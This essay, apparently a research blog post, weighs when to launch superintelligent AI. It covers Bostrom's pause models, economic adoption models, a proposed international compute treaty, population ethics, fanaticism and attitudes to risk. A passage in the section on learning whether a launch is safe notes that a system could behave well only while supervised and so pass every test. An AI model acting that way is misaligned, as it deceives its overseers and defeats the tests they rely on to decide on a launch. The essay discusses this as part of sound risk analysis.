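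A commenter on Bostrom's post worried that the launch would never come, because anyone who repeated the calculation later would get the same wait again. In Bostrom's basic model, the remaining wait gets shorter because the risk falls in the meantime. But he says the launch could still be postponed repeatedly in practice if healthy, middle-aged people always make the decision. They may prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may later prefer the same.

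### A short pause after the capability exists

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Safety researchers can study only weaker systems until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They can then examine the AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

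In his examples, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI is available, 25% a year for the following year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. On this schedule, safety work removes 30% of the risk in the first 3.6 months and nearly half within the first 1.3 years.

If AGI were available today and the slower five-year rate applied, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. After the 1.3-year pause, a starting risk of 50% would still be 26% at launch.

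These pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes safety work slows down, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. So their length depends mostly on his assumed schedule, which he has no measurements to support. If the 25% stage lasted five years instead of one, the best pause for a 50% risk would be several years long.

He also considers what to do if people can control how soon AGI arrives. In many of his examples, the best plan is to build AGI sooner and then pause before launching it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one, AGI would normally arrive in five years, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work before AGI exists lowers it by 10% a year. The best plan is then to build AGI immediately and launch it 1.3 years later, when the risk is about 10%.

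One commenter compared this plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The plan is dangerous if the pause never happens. Companies that rush to build AGI and then launch it immediately take the full 20% risk. If they had waited the five years, the risk would have been 12% even without a pause.

The best length of the pause also depends on the death rate during it. Bostrom expects systems just short of AGI to make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons or by provoking a war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for an 80% starting risk would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. If medicine cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause for a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 15 years at a discount rate of 1.5%.

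### Learning whether a launch is safe

A fixed launch date can't reflect what people learn while they wait, so Bostrom models a launch rule that responds to safety tests. In his model, the risk when AGI arrives is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. Decision-makers launch once the results are good enough.

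Under the same schedule as before, with AGI available today, the average wait is 1.4 years if the initial risk is 1% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Compared with launching on the best fixed date, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another example, testing brings the average launch forward by two years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

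The improvement is small because the tests are weak. A system with a 20% risk passes a test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, so a few passes can't distinguish between the two systems.

The model also relies on the assumption that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. If a system behaves well only while it is supervised, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it could pass every test, and the good results would hasten the launch of a dangerous system. Häggström points to growing evidence that current systems already have some of the awareness needed to behave this way.

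*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of a similar problem, for harms short of extinction. In the model, industries can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to do more harm than good, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back.

In this model, people learn simply by waiting, because every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose they think the technology has a 50% chance of being harmful, and that if it is, the harm would appear at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to 27%.

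An industry should switch to the new technology when the gain from using it this year exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The expected loss is the chance that disaster strikes this year, multiplied by the chance that the industry can't go back and by the lasting damage if it can't. The least dangerous industries should therefore switch first, and the rest should follow slowly until people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. Delay is valuable even to Acemoglu and Lensman's planner, who has no special dislike of risk, because an industry that switches may be unable to go back.

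Faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the potential harm grows with the technology's power, faster growth makes a disaster more destructive. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This second reason is weaker in Bostrom's models, where some people die before the benefits arrive. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the only loss from waiting is output, so their case for slower adoption fits the interests of a lasting society better than those of a patient with a few years left.

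In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans questions whether people learn anything by waiting. Some harms may appear only when many people use a technology, in which case faster adoption reveals them sooner.

An example based on his model shows how much the decision depends on whether people can learn about harm and then stop using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally important periods but may also do harm worth 3 in each. If people can learn nothing, using AI is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below 33%. If full use in the first period reveals any harm and people can then stop, the limit rises to 50%. If they can't stop, full use from the start is best only when the chance is below 20%, and a smaller trial is better when it is somewhat higher.

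Gans's argument works best for the harms he discusses, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. It doesn't justify a launch that might kill everyone, because if it did, nobody would be left to learn from it. People can still learn about stronger systems by using weaker ones if both fail in similar ways.

### Whether a pause would work in practice

In the models, people can simply choose to delay. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good and lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. Defenders of a pause have answers to many of these concerns.

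One danger of pausing too early is that people might decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. A commenter on Bostrom's post said this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but is unlikely in 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that waiting could make a pause impossible to enforce, because AI chips may spread and systems may begin to improve themselves. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation.

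A pause might also push AI development into secret projects, military programmes or less careful countries. Scher and colleagues accept that this would defeat a partial pause. They estimate that a US-only pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would gain a couple of years.

They therefore propose a worldwide agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

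Even a global halt could end badly if chips and algorithms kept improving during it, because developers could make a sudden leap afterwards that left no time to adapt. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by tracking new chips and restricting research that leads towards superintelligence. But these controls increase another danger on Bostrom's list, that enforcing a pause leads to a more totalitarian world. The commenter replied that governments control nuclear material without global totalitarianism. Policing research is more intrusive than guarding uranium, however, and the proposed agreement relies on interviews and whistleblowers as well as inspections. Its supporters concede that it carries some authoritarian risk, but they think the present course carries more.

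Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. Scher and colleagues would keep their pause in place until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. A pause that long may be right for someone who wants to protect humanity's future, as in the 39-year example, but most people alive today might never see the benefits.

He finds it more attractive for the leading company to use up its lead by pausing alone. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, and on his schedule, even a six-month pause after AGI exists would lower a 50% risk only to 33%.

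The commenter's broadest reply was that many of these problems would arise only if a pause failed. That is true, but people who call for a pause can't guarantee that it will succeed, so they have to consider how likely it is to work.

The simplified model gives a rough estimate of how likely a pause must be to work to be worth supporting. If a failed pause delays the launch for the full nine years without making it safer, people who want to see a successful launch themselves should support a pause only if it has at least a 43% chance of working. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival and plans a 39-year pause, a 4% chance is enough. If failure also raises the risk at launch from 50% to 60%, for example by moving development to less careful countries, the required chances rise to 57% and 20%.

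## Future generations and very small probabilities

In the example with a 39-year wait, someone who wanted to live to see the launch would have waited only 9 years. The longer wait suits people with an impersonal view, who also count people who may or may not come to exist. People with a person-affecting view count only those who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom has written influential papers from both points of view, 23 years apart.

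### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster contains about 10 trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives.

His larger estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. Advanced technology might use one star's energy to perform 10^42 computing operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10^17. At that rate, each star could support 10^25 minds and the whole supercluster 10^38, so a century's delay would mean about 10^38 fewer lives.

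Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed overwhelmingly important. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so by this reasoning, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

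Bostrom's figure of 10 million years leaves out the danger of waiting. If other threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, as in the 39-year example, lowering the risk of a launch from 10% to 9% justifies a wait of only about 11 years. If they carry a 0.1% risk each century, it justifies a wait of about 1,100 years. Bostrom's figure shows how little lost time matters to the total, but it is a poor guide to how long humanity should wait.

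In the same essay, Bostrom also considered people already alive. If none of them could live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He counted that as a very large disaster, comparable to poverty and disease, but not one that outweighs everything else. He also thought it overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension in their lifetimes below 1%. Given that chance, existing people would have a great deal to gain from advanced technology if it arrived soon enough for them to benefit.

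Bostrom's 2026 paper develops this second argument in detail, so it doesn't contradict the first. Bostrom now writes about a different group, a focus Häggström calls "very uncharacteristic of him". In 2016 Häggström worried that politicians might take Bostrom's calculations about future lives literally, and he now has the same worry about the calculations that leave those lives out.

### What each view has to defend

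The person-affecting view starts from the idea that nobody suffers by never being born. On this view, making existing people happy is good, but adding another happy person to the world is neither good nor bad. Philosophers call this second claim the intuition of neutrality.

The person-affecting view has a problem because almost any large decision changes who will be born. People meet different partners and conceive at different times, and within a few generations the whole population is made up of people who would not otherwise have existed. Suppose a government launches an AI that makes everyone alive today rich but leaves the people of 2300 poor and powerless. Without the launch, those people would never have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the launch has made nobody worse off, so a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to object. Its defenders can add that creating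 miserable lives is wrong, but then they have to explain why a possible person's misery counts and their happiness doesn't.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. In a world of eight billion people, the second war would kill 80 million more, a small addition to 7.9 billion deaths if only existing people count. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse because it would also prevent everything humanity might have become. The survey by Schubert and colleagues suggests that not everyone shares that judgement.

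Someone with an impersonal view must defend the claim that creating a happy life is good in much the same way as saving one. If the future could hold 10^16 people, a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of reaching it is worth ten billion lives. Killing seven billion of the eight billion people alive today would then be justified if it achieved that increase, unless some moral rule forbids it. The view also implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

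Giving future people less weight doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If each counts for a millionth as much as a person alive today, 10^16 of them still outweigh everyone alive. Discounting by date is more effective. At 3% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for less than a trillionth of a life today. Bostrom's argument depends on little or no such discounting, and Jones's break-even risk for an AI that brings only wealth also falls towards zero as the discount rate approaches zero. But a discount this steep is hard to justify for lives, because a person's pain is just as severe if it happens later.

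### How many future people to expect

The figure of 10^16 future lives comes from Bostrom's essay on existential risk prevention. He assumed that a billion people will live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and that each will live for a century. He considered the figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to last a billion years. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires an existential risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15–20% for this century. If it stayed at 20% per century, a population of a billion could expect only four billion future lives. At 1% per century,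 the figure is 100 billion.

Thorstad also argues that the number of people Earth can support is weak evidence of how many there will be. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. Demographers project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction.

These estimates make an enormous difference to the cost of a small risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Multiplying that chance by eight billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths, and multiplying it by 10^16 gives ten billion. Thorstad's figures for the future fall much closer to the lower number:

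| Who counts | Expected lives lost from a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 8,000 |
| Also 4 billion future people (20% risk every century) | 12,000 |
| Also 25 billion future people (low birth rates) | 33,000 |
| Also 100 billion future people (1% risk every century) | 108,000 |
| 10^16 future people | 10 billion |

In the middle rows, counting future people makes the risk 1.5 to 14 times as bad, but people alive today still account for a substantial part of the total.

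Thorstad takes the argument further in *High risk, low reward*. If the risk is the same in every century, eliminating this century's risk adds, on average, only one more century of human life, because the next century is just as dangerous. This holds whether the risk is 2% or 20%. People who expect the risk to stay high permanently therefore have less reason than they think to consider reducing it astronomically valuable.

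The exception is a "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's term for a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life at today's level. The same cut is worth only 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1% a century, and a tenth of a century if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries.

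Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will make humanity safe so soon, but he leaves aside the possibility that AI will, which matters most for a choice about superintelligence. Bostrom expects a well-aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases. If he is right, surviving the launch could lead to a very long and safe future, and the loss from a failed launch would be much larger than Thorstad's lower figures suggest. Current birth rates would also be a poor guide to a world where people live for centuries or digital minds exist.

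The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a more general reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever make extinction nearly impossible, and only a 10% chance that it would otherwise survive long enough to do so. Preventing a catastrophe now is then a hundred times less valuable. But if the future could hold 10^52 people, as some estimate, a hundredth of that number is still far more than the number of people alive today.

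The arithmetic is correct, because the largest possible outcome dominates an average even when it is unlikely. The result therefore depends almost entirely on scenarios for which nobody has evidence. One commenter objected that larger promised rewards are usually less likely to be received, and saw no reason for astronomical ones to be different.

### Why survival may not be enough

The calculations so far treat one surviving civilization as about as good as another. MacAskill rejects this assumption in the *Better Futures* essays. He separates the chance that humanity survives from the value of the future if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future that follows is worth 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it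 to 80%.

He thinks a future could look wonderful and still miss most of its potential because of a single lasting mistake. If digital minds can suffer, for example, a rich and peaceful society that treats billions of them as property might be a moral disaster. Its citizens might never discover the mistake or care enough to correct it.

This argument relies on the best feasible future being far better than a very good one. Someone who thinks that a safe, free and prosperous world achieves most of what matters will find 10% much too low. But the argument also raises the question of whether AI would make the long-run future better or worse, which survival estimates leave out.

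A version of the break-even formula shows how much this matters. Let s0 be the chance that humanity reaches a long future without advanced AI, and s1 the chance that it does so after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of those futures. If people alive today are a negligible part of the total, the break-even risk is

1 − (s0 × q0)/(s1 × q1)

If s0 is 90%, s1 is 99% and the long-run future is equally good with or without AI, the break-even risk is 9%. It rises to 55% if AI makes that future twice as good. If AI makes it half as good, even a perfectly safe launch is a mistake.

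The number of future people, whether 10^16 or 10^52, multiplies both sides of the formula and cancels out. A vast future can make today's interests negligible, but whether to build AI still depends on how dangerous the world would be without AI and what kind of world AI would leave behind.

### Pascal's wager and fanaticism

Häggström is wary of his own figure of ten billion deaths because he reached it by multiplying a very small probability by a very large number. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used the same method to argue for belief in God. He reasoned that faith requires only a limited sacrifice in this life and brings an infinite reward if God exists, so even a small chance that God exists makes faith the better bet. The standard objection is that the same calculation supports other imaginable gods, including one who rewards only unbelievers.

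Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it prefers a tiny chance of a large enough prize to any certain good. However small the chance, some prize is large enough. Expected value theory is fanatical whenever value has no upper limit.

Avoiding fanaticism is surprisingly hard, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in their 2024 paper *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The trade looks excellent. He then offers 100 years, with the chance again reduced by 0.1%, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket that promises 10^50,000 years of life but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

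Each trade multiplied the prize by ten for a minute increase in risk, but together they exchanged a guaranteed year for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Beckstead and Thomas see three possible responses, all unattractive. Someone following a reckless theory accepts every trade. Someone following a timid theory refuses a trade somewhere along the way, giving up an enormously larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third response is to say that every ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first, which leaves no consistent ranking to act on.

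Jones's models are reckless when gamma is 1 or less and timid when gamma is 2, because a gamma of 2 puts a ceiling on the value of life. The timid version seems far more sensible at today's level of wealth, but it gives strange results for people who are already very rich. Someone who consumed 1,000 times as much as the average American today, and expected no further growth, would turn down infinite consumption if it came with a 1 in 5,000 risk of death.

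Hayden Wilkinson's 2022 paper *In Defense of Fanaticism* argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Suppose there is a ceiling on how good the whole history of the world can be, so that each additional happy life adds less than the one before. The value of a gamble today then depends on how close history is to the ceiling, and therefore on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt. We might then have to consult archaeologists before deciding whether to launch an AI, which would be absurd. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism will sometimes refuse a gamble even though they know that they would accept it if they learned more, whatever they learned.

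These are serious problems for any theory that tries to rank all gambles consistently. But fanaticism is almost impossible to follow in practice. Häggström notes that small events can set off global catastrophes, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. He guesses that crossing a street has more than a 1 in 10^30 chance of setting one off. With the largest estimates of the future population, that chance amounts to trillions of expected deaths. Staying at home also carries tiny chances of catastrophe, and nobody can tell which choice carries the larger risk.

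Häggström would give the 8,000 expected deaths very serious weight, but he won't declare a one-in-a-million risk forbidden based on that calculation alone.

### Ignoring minute probabilities

A simpler response is to treat probabilities below some limit as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested a limit of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Häggström's one-in-a-million risk would still count in full under Monton's limit, though Buffon would ignore it.

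Any such limit is arbitrary and makes a trivial difference in probability decisive. With Buffon's limit, a 1 in 9,999 chance of extinction could outweigh every other consideration, while a 1 in 10,001 chance would be ignored.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the danger. A 1% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, is about a 1 in 9 million chance in any particular hour. Someone who considered each hour separately would ignore the entire risk. One could add up similar outcomes before applying the limit, but would then need a rule for deciding which outcomes are similar enough.

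Repeated choices cause the same trouble. If companies released 7,000 AI systems, each with slightly less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, a regulator who ignored the risk of each release would have allowed about a 50% chance of human extinction. Small risks are therefore safe to ignore only if there are few of them, which is hard to promise for a technology that companies update every few weeks.

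### A tiny chance of utopia

People usually cite tiny probabilities as a reason for caution, but they can also be used to support a reckless launch, much as Pascal used them to argue for pursuing a prize. Suppose superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of giving everyone a billion years of life and otherwise kills them all. Launching it gives each person 1,000 expected years, compared with the 40 they can expect now. If every year counts equally, the gamble is worth taking even at a 99.9999% risk of extinction.

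Opponents can answer with equally extreme possibilities, such as a tiny chance that AI causes suffering on an astronomical scale. Each side can keep claiming larger stakes, and the conclusion then depends on the ratio between two probabilities that nobody can estimate.

If infinite values are possible, expected value may not give an answer. Bostrom restricts his 2026 paper to ordinary considerations and notes in a footnote that people's expected remaining life might otherwise be infinite both with and without superintelligence. A commenter on the reply to Thorstad similarly argues that if one action has infinite expected value because of a small chance of an infinite reward, then so does every other action that leaves some chance of that reward.

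An enormous prize is a much weaker argument for launching immediately than for launching at some point. In Bostrom's timing models, the best launch date changes little when life afterwards is assumed to be 10,000 times as good as life now rather than a smaller improvement. Early and late launches offer the same prize, so the choice between them depends on which gives people the better chance of receiving it. Even someone willing to risk everything for utopia may therefore do better to wait.

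### Whether this matters for risks of 1% to 50%

Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far too large to raise Pascal's problem. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and Irving's 50% to four billion. People insure their houses against less likely events. The median AI researcher's 5% in 2023 and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both above the limits below which Buffon and Monton would ignore a risk. Only the scenario linked to LeCun, with a risk below 0.01%, would fall under Buffon's limit, and Monton would still count it unless the risk were billions of times smaller.

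Estimates of the size of the future still depend on very small probabilities. Even if the risk from AI is 10%, the chance that humanity would otherwise fill the Virgo Supercluster with 10^38 minds might be minute, and nobody knows how minute. A large risk from AI therefore makes the claim that future people outweigh everyone alive less necessary for showing that the risk deserves attention, but it doesn't support the claim itself.

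Very small probabilities also matter for what one person can achieve. A researcher whose work lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, although the work will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Ignoring such contributions would be a mistake if many people make them, because 10,000 researchers with the same effect would together lower the risk by one percentage point.

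Häggström puts the current risk in double digits and has come to see arguments about the distant future as "an impractical detour". He asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone alive by 2030. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously without counting future people, but it doesn't show that the gamble on AI is a bad one. In Bostrom's basic model, a 10% risk is worth taking for existing people if success adds more than 4.4 years to the average life. Anyone who sets future generations aside needs another reason to refuse that gamble, such as a stronger aversion to the worst outcome or an objection to imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it.

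## How cautious to be when others bear the risk

A strong aversion to the worst outcome and a duty to be careful with other people's lives both lower the acceptable risk, even for a decision-maker who is entitled to choose for everyone.

### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

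His reason was mostly curiosity. He wanted to know what came before the Big Bang, how gravity works at the quantum level and why anything exists. Writing in 2023, he also imagined an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

By the break-even formula, a limit of 2% means that the answers would make the world only about 2% better than the baseline. Aaronson's definition leaves out cures, longer lives and wealth, which might justify a higher limit. Häggström gives an example with a much smaller benefit, in which a taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse, including people who would accept a 1% risk of death from surgery. A Faust parameter therefore means little without a description of the benefit.

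Häggström takes Aaronson's main reason to be the hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers. That hope is more prominent in Aaronson's follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he explains that his Faust parameter was never an estimate of the actual risk. He gives a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity. If both estimates are right, AI leaves humanity's chance of survival about the same or better, and it brings other benefits as well.

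The estimate has little basis, however. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson jokes that he took the geometric mean of about 50%, which his most worried friends would consider sane, and about 0.1%, which his other friends would. He has since moved towards the worried side. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book it recommends, he writes that the least he can do is update his views, since he failed to see as far ahead as those who warned of the danger. If he now puts the risk well above 2%, curiosity alone no longer justifies taking it by his own standard.

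Häggström also warns against applying the limit to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He estimates that extinction would be more likely than survival after "a few dozen releases". If the risks are independent, this happens at the 35th release, when the chance of survival falls to about 49% (0.98^35). To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

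The risks of successive releases may not be independent. If one flaw in the usual training methods is the only danger, the total risk can't exceed the chance that the flaw exists, and each safe release is slight evidence that it doesn't. But a company that uses the whole 2% of acceptable risk on one product still leaves none for its later products or its competitors, and a single chatbot provides much less benefit than answers to all of humanity's greatest questions would.

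### Giving the worst outcome extra weight

Someone can value an outcome highly and still give little weight to a small chance of getting it. The philosopher Lara Buchak built a theory of rational choice around this kind of risk avoidance. It differs from diminishing returns, which concern how much better a second century of life is than nothing, because it concerns how much a one-in-two chance of that century should count.

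In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) describes a student choosing between music school and law school. Success as a musician is worth 10 to the student, success as a lawyer 1, and failure at either 0. Music offers a 10% chance of success and law a 99% chance. The expected values are 1 for music and 0.99 for law, so music is slightly better. A risk-avoidant student might square each chance of success before multiplying. Music is then worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, and law about 0.98. Law would remain the better choice for this student even if success in music were worth 90.

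Squaring is only one possible risk function, and Buchak lets each person have their own. The function turns the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a weight. It must give impossible benefits no weight and certain benefits full weight, and it can never give a higher probability less weight than a lower one. She thinks no argument shows whether a life that avoids disaster is better than one that takes its chances. People who agree on all the values and probabilities can therefore reasonably choose differently.

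With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts from the value of the worst one. It then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Using the 2023 survey medians again, there is a 10% chance of a utopia worth 10, an 85% chance of staying at the baseline, worth 1, and a 5% chance of collapse, worth 0. The chance of at least the baseline is 95%, so the gain from collapse to the baseline adds 0.95² × 1, or 0.90. The gain from the baseline to utopia adds 0.1² × 9, or 0.09. The total is 0.99, slightly less than the baseline, although the expected value is 1.85.

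If the only possible outcomes are utopia and extinction, a person who squares probabilities should go ahead when (1 − p)² × G is greater than S, which means

p < 1 − √(S/G)

Squaring makes the worse half of the possibilities count three times as much as the better half. Buchak suggests that counting it five times as much is close to the limit of reasonable caution. The last column of the table applies that limit, extended to other probabilities by raising them to the power of 2.6:

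| Value of success, as a multiple of the baseline | Break-even risk by expected value | With squared probabilities | Near the limit of reasonable caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 18% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 24% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% | 59% |
| 35 (Bostrom's 1,400 years) | 97% | 83% | 75% |

Squaring the probability of survival roughly halves a small break-even risk and reduces a large one by a smaller proportion. Jones's 4.9% for fast growth with a gamma of 2 falls to 2.5%, half the median researcher's estimate of 5%. His 29% for the case where AI also doubles lifespans falls to 16%. Bostrom's 35%, for a life of 1,400 years with discounting and diminishing returns, falls to 19%.

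Risk avoidance also can't explain every refusal. Häggström guessed that most people would reject even a 1% risk of death for a chance to live to 1,000. For someone near the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable caution, refusing makes sense only if such a life is less than 3% better than an ordinary one. Anyone who refuses must either see little value in the extra centuries or be more cautious than that limit allows.

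Risk avoidance does not always favour leaving things as they are. If a successful launch raises humanity's chance of a long future from 90% to 99% and leaves that future equally good, the break-even risk is 9% with or without squaring, because both choices aim at the same outcome and the better one makes it more likely. So if AI's main benefit is protection from other catastrophes, as in Häggström's reading of Aaronson, a cautious person and a bold one should choose alike. Their choices can differ when AI offers a better but less secure future. If a successful launch in this example also made the future twice as good, the break-even risk would be 55% by expected value but 36% with squaring.

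Buchak notes that attitudes to risk matter most for large gambles that people take only once. Someone who flips a coin a thousand times, winning $10 for each head, will almost certainly win close to $5,000, so even a cautious person should prefer this to a guaranteed $4 per flip. Repeated AI releases don't offer this protection, because extinction would leave no later releases to make up for the loss.

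### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

If many attitudes to risk are reasonable, a decision-maker has to decide whose to use. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) describes an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but slightly relieve a pulled muscle. People may reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for the acquaintance.

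Buchak concludes that when choosing for someone else, we should follow that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude within reason. She thinks that if a sizeable minority wouldn't take a risk, the majority's willingness isn't a good enough reason to take it for someone else, even though most people's preference for chocolate is a good reason to buy a stranger chocolate ice cream.

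Buchak applies this rule to climate policy, where the people affected include future generations whose attitudes nobody can know. She favours costly measures against even a fairly small risk of disaster. Her rule is milder than a strong precautionary principle, under which only the worst case counts, because it gives good outcomes some weight. For AI, the rule corresponds to the last column of the table, where a launch that doubled the value of everyone's life could carry a risk of up to 24%. It would rule out such a launch at Irving's 50% but allow it at Hubinger's 10%. Justifying a limit far below 1% requires a different argument or a much lower estimate of utopia's value.

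The rule has a larger effect when only some people benefit. Buchak asks what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member of society they will be. If a successful launch gives one person in ten 1,400 years and leaves everyone else with 40, the break-even risk by expected value is 77%. But someone behind the veil has only a one-in-ten chance of the long life even if the launch succeeds. Squaring reduces the weight of that chance to one in a hundred, and the break-even risk falls to 14%. The 14% depends on Buchak's assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, which Weithman (2025) rejects in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*.

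Philosophers also disagree about the duty to be cautious on behalf of others. Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) reviews the debate using the example of a patient who faces two treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years, and the other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second has the smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but a cautious patient could reasonably choose the first. Thoma describes three positions on which attitude to risk a doctor may take when choosing for the patient: any reasonable attitude, only one particular attitude (such as risk neutrality), or only the patient's own.

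Thoma points out that Buchak doesn't explain why a complaint of "too risky" should count for more than a complaint of "too cautious". One defence is that a decision-maker should prioritise the worst-off of a person's possible future selves, as a fair society might prioritise its worst-off members. But this would justify caution even for a patient known to be bold, whose wishes Buchak would follow. Thoma also reports Hecht's argument that boldness is permissible when it gives someone their only chance of a minimally decent life. This could support an early launch on behalf of people who are dying or very poor, but not on behalf of others.

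According to Thoma, the answer depends partly on what an attitude to risk is. It may only be a way to pursue other goals. If so, a doctor who picks the riskier treatment for a cautious patient and gets lucky has given the patient everything they wanted. But if people value security for its own sake, the doctor took something from the patient even though the treatment worked. Thoma finds no consensus on this and no conclusive argument for any of the three positions.

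In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) keeps part of Buchak's rule and weakens the rest. He imagines eight mountaineers roped together, so that if the leader falls, they all fall. She must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back, although they all agree on the probabilities and on how good or bad each outcome would be. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which gives the cautious minority more weight than its numbers alone would.

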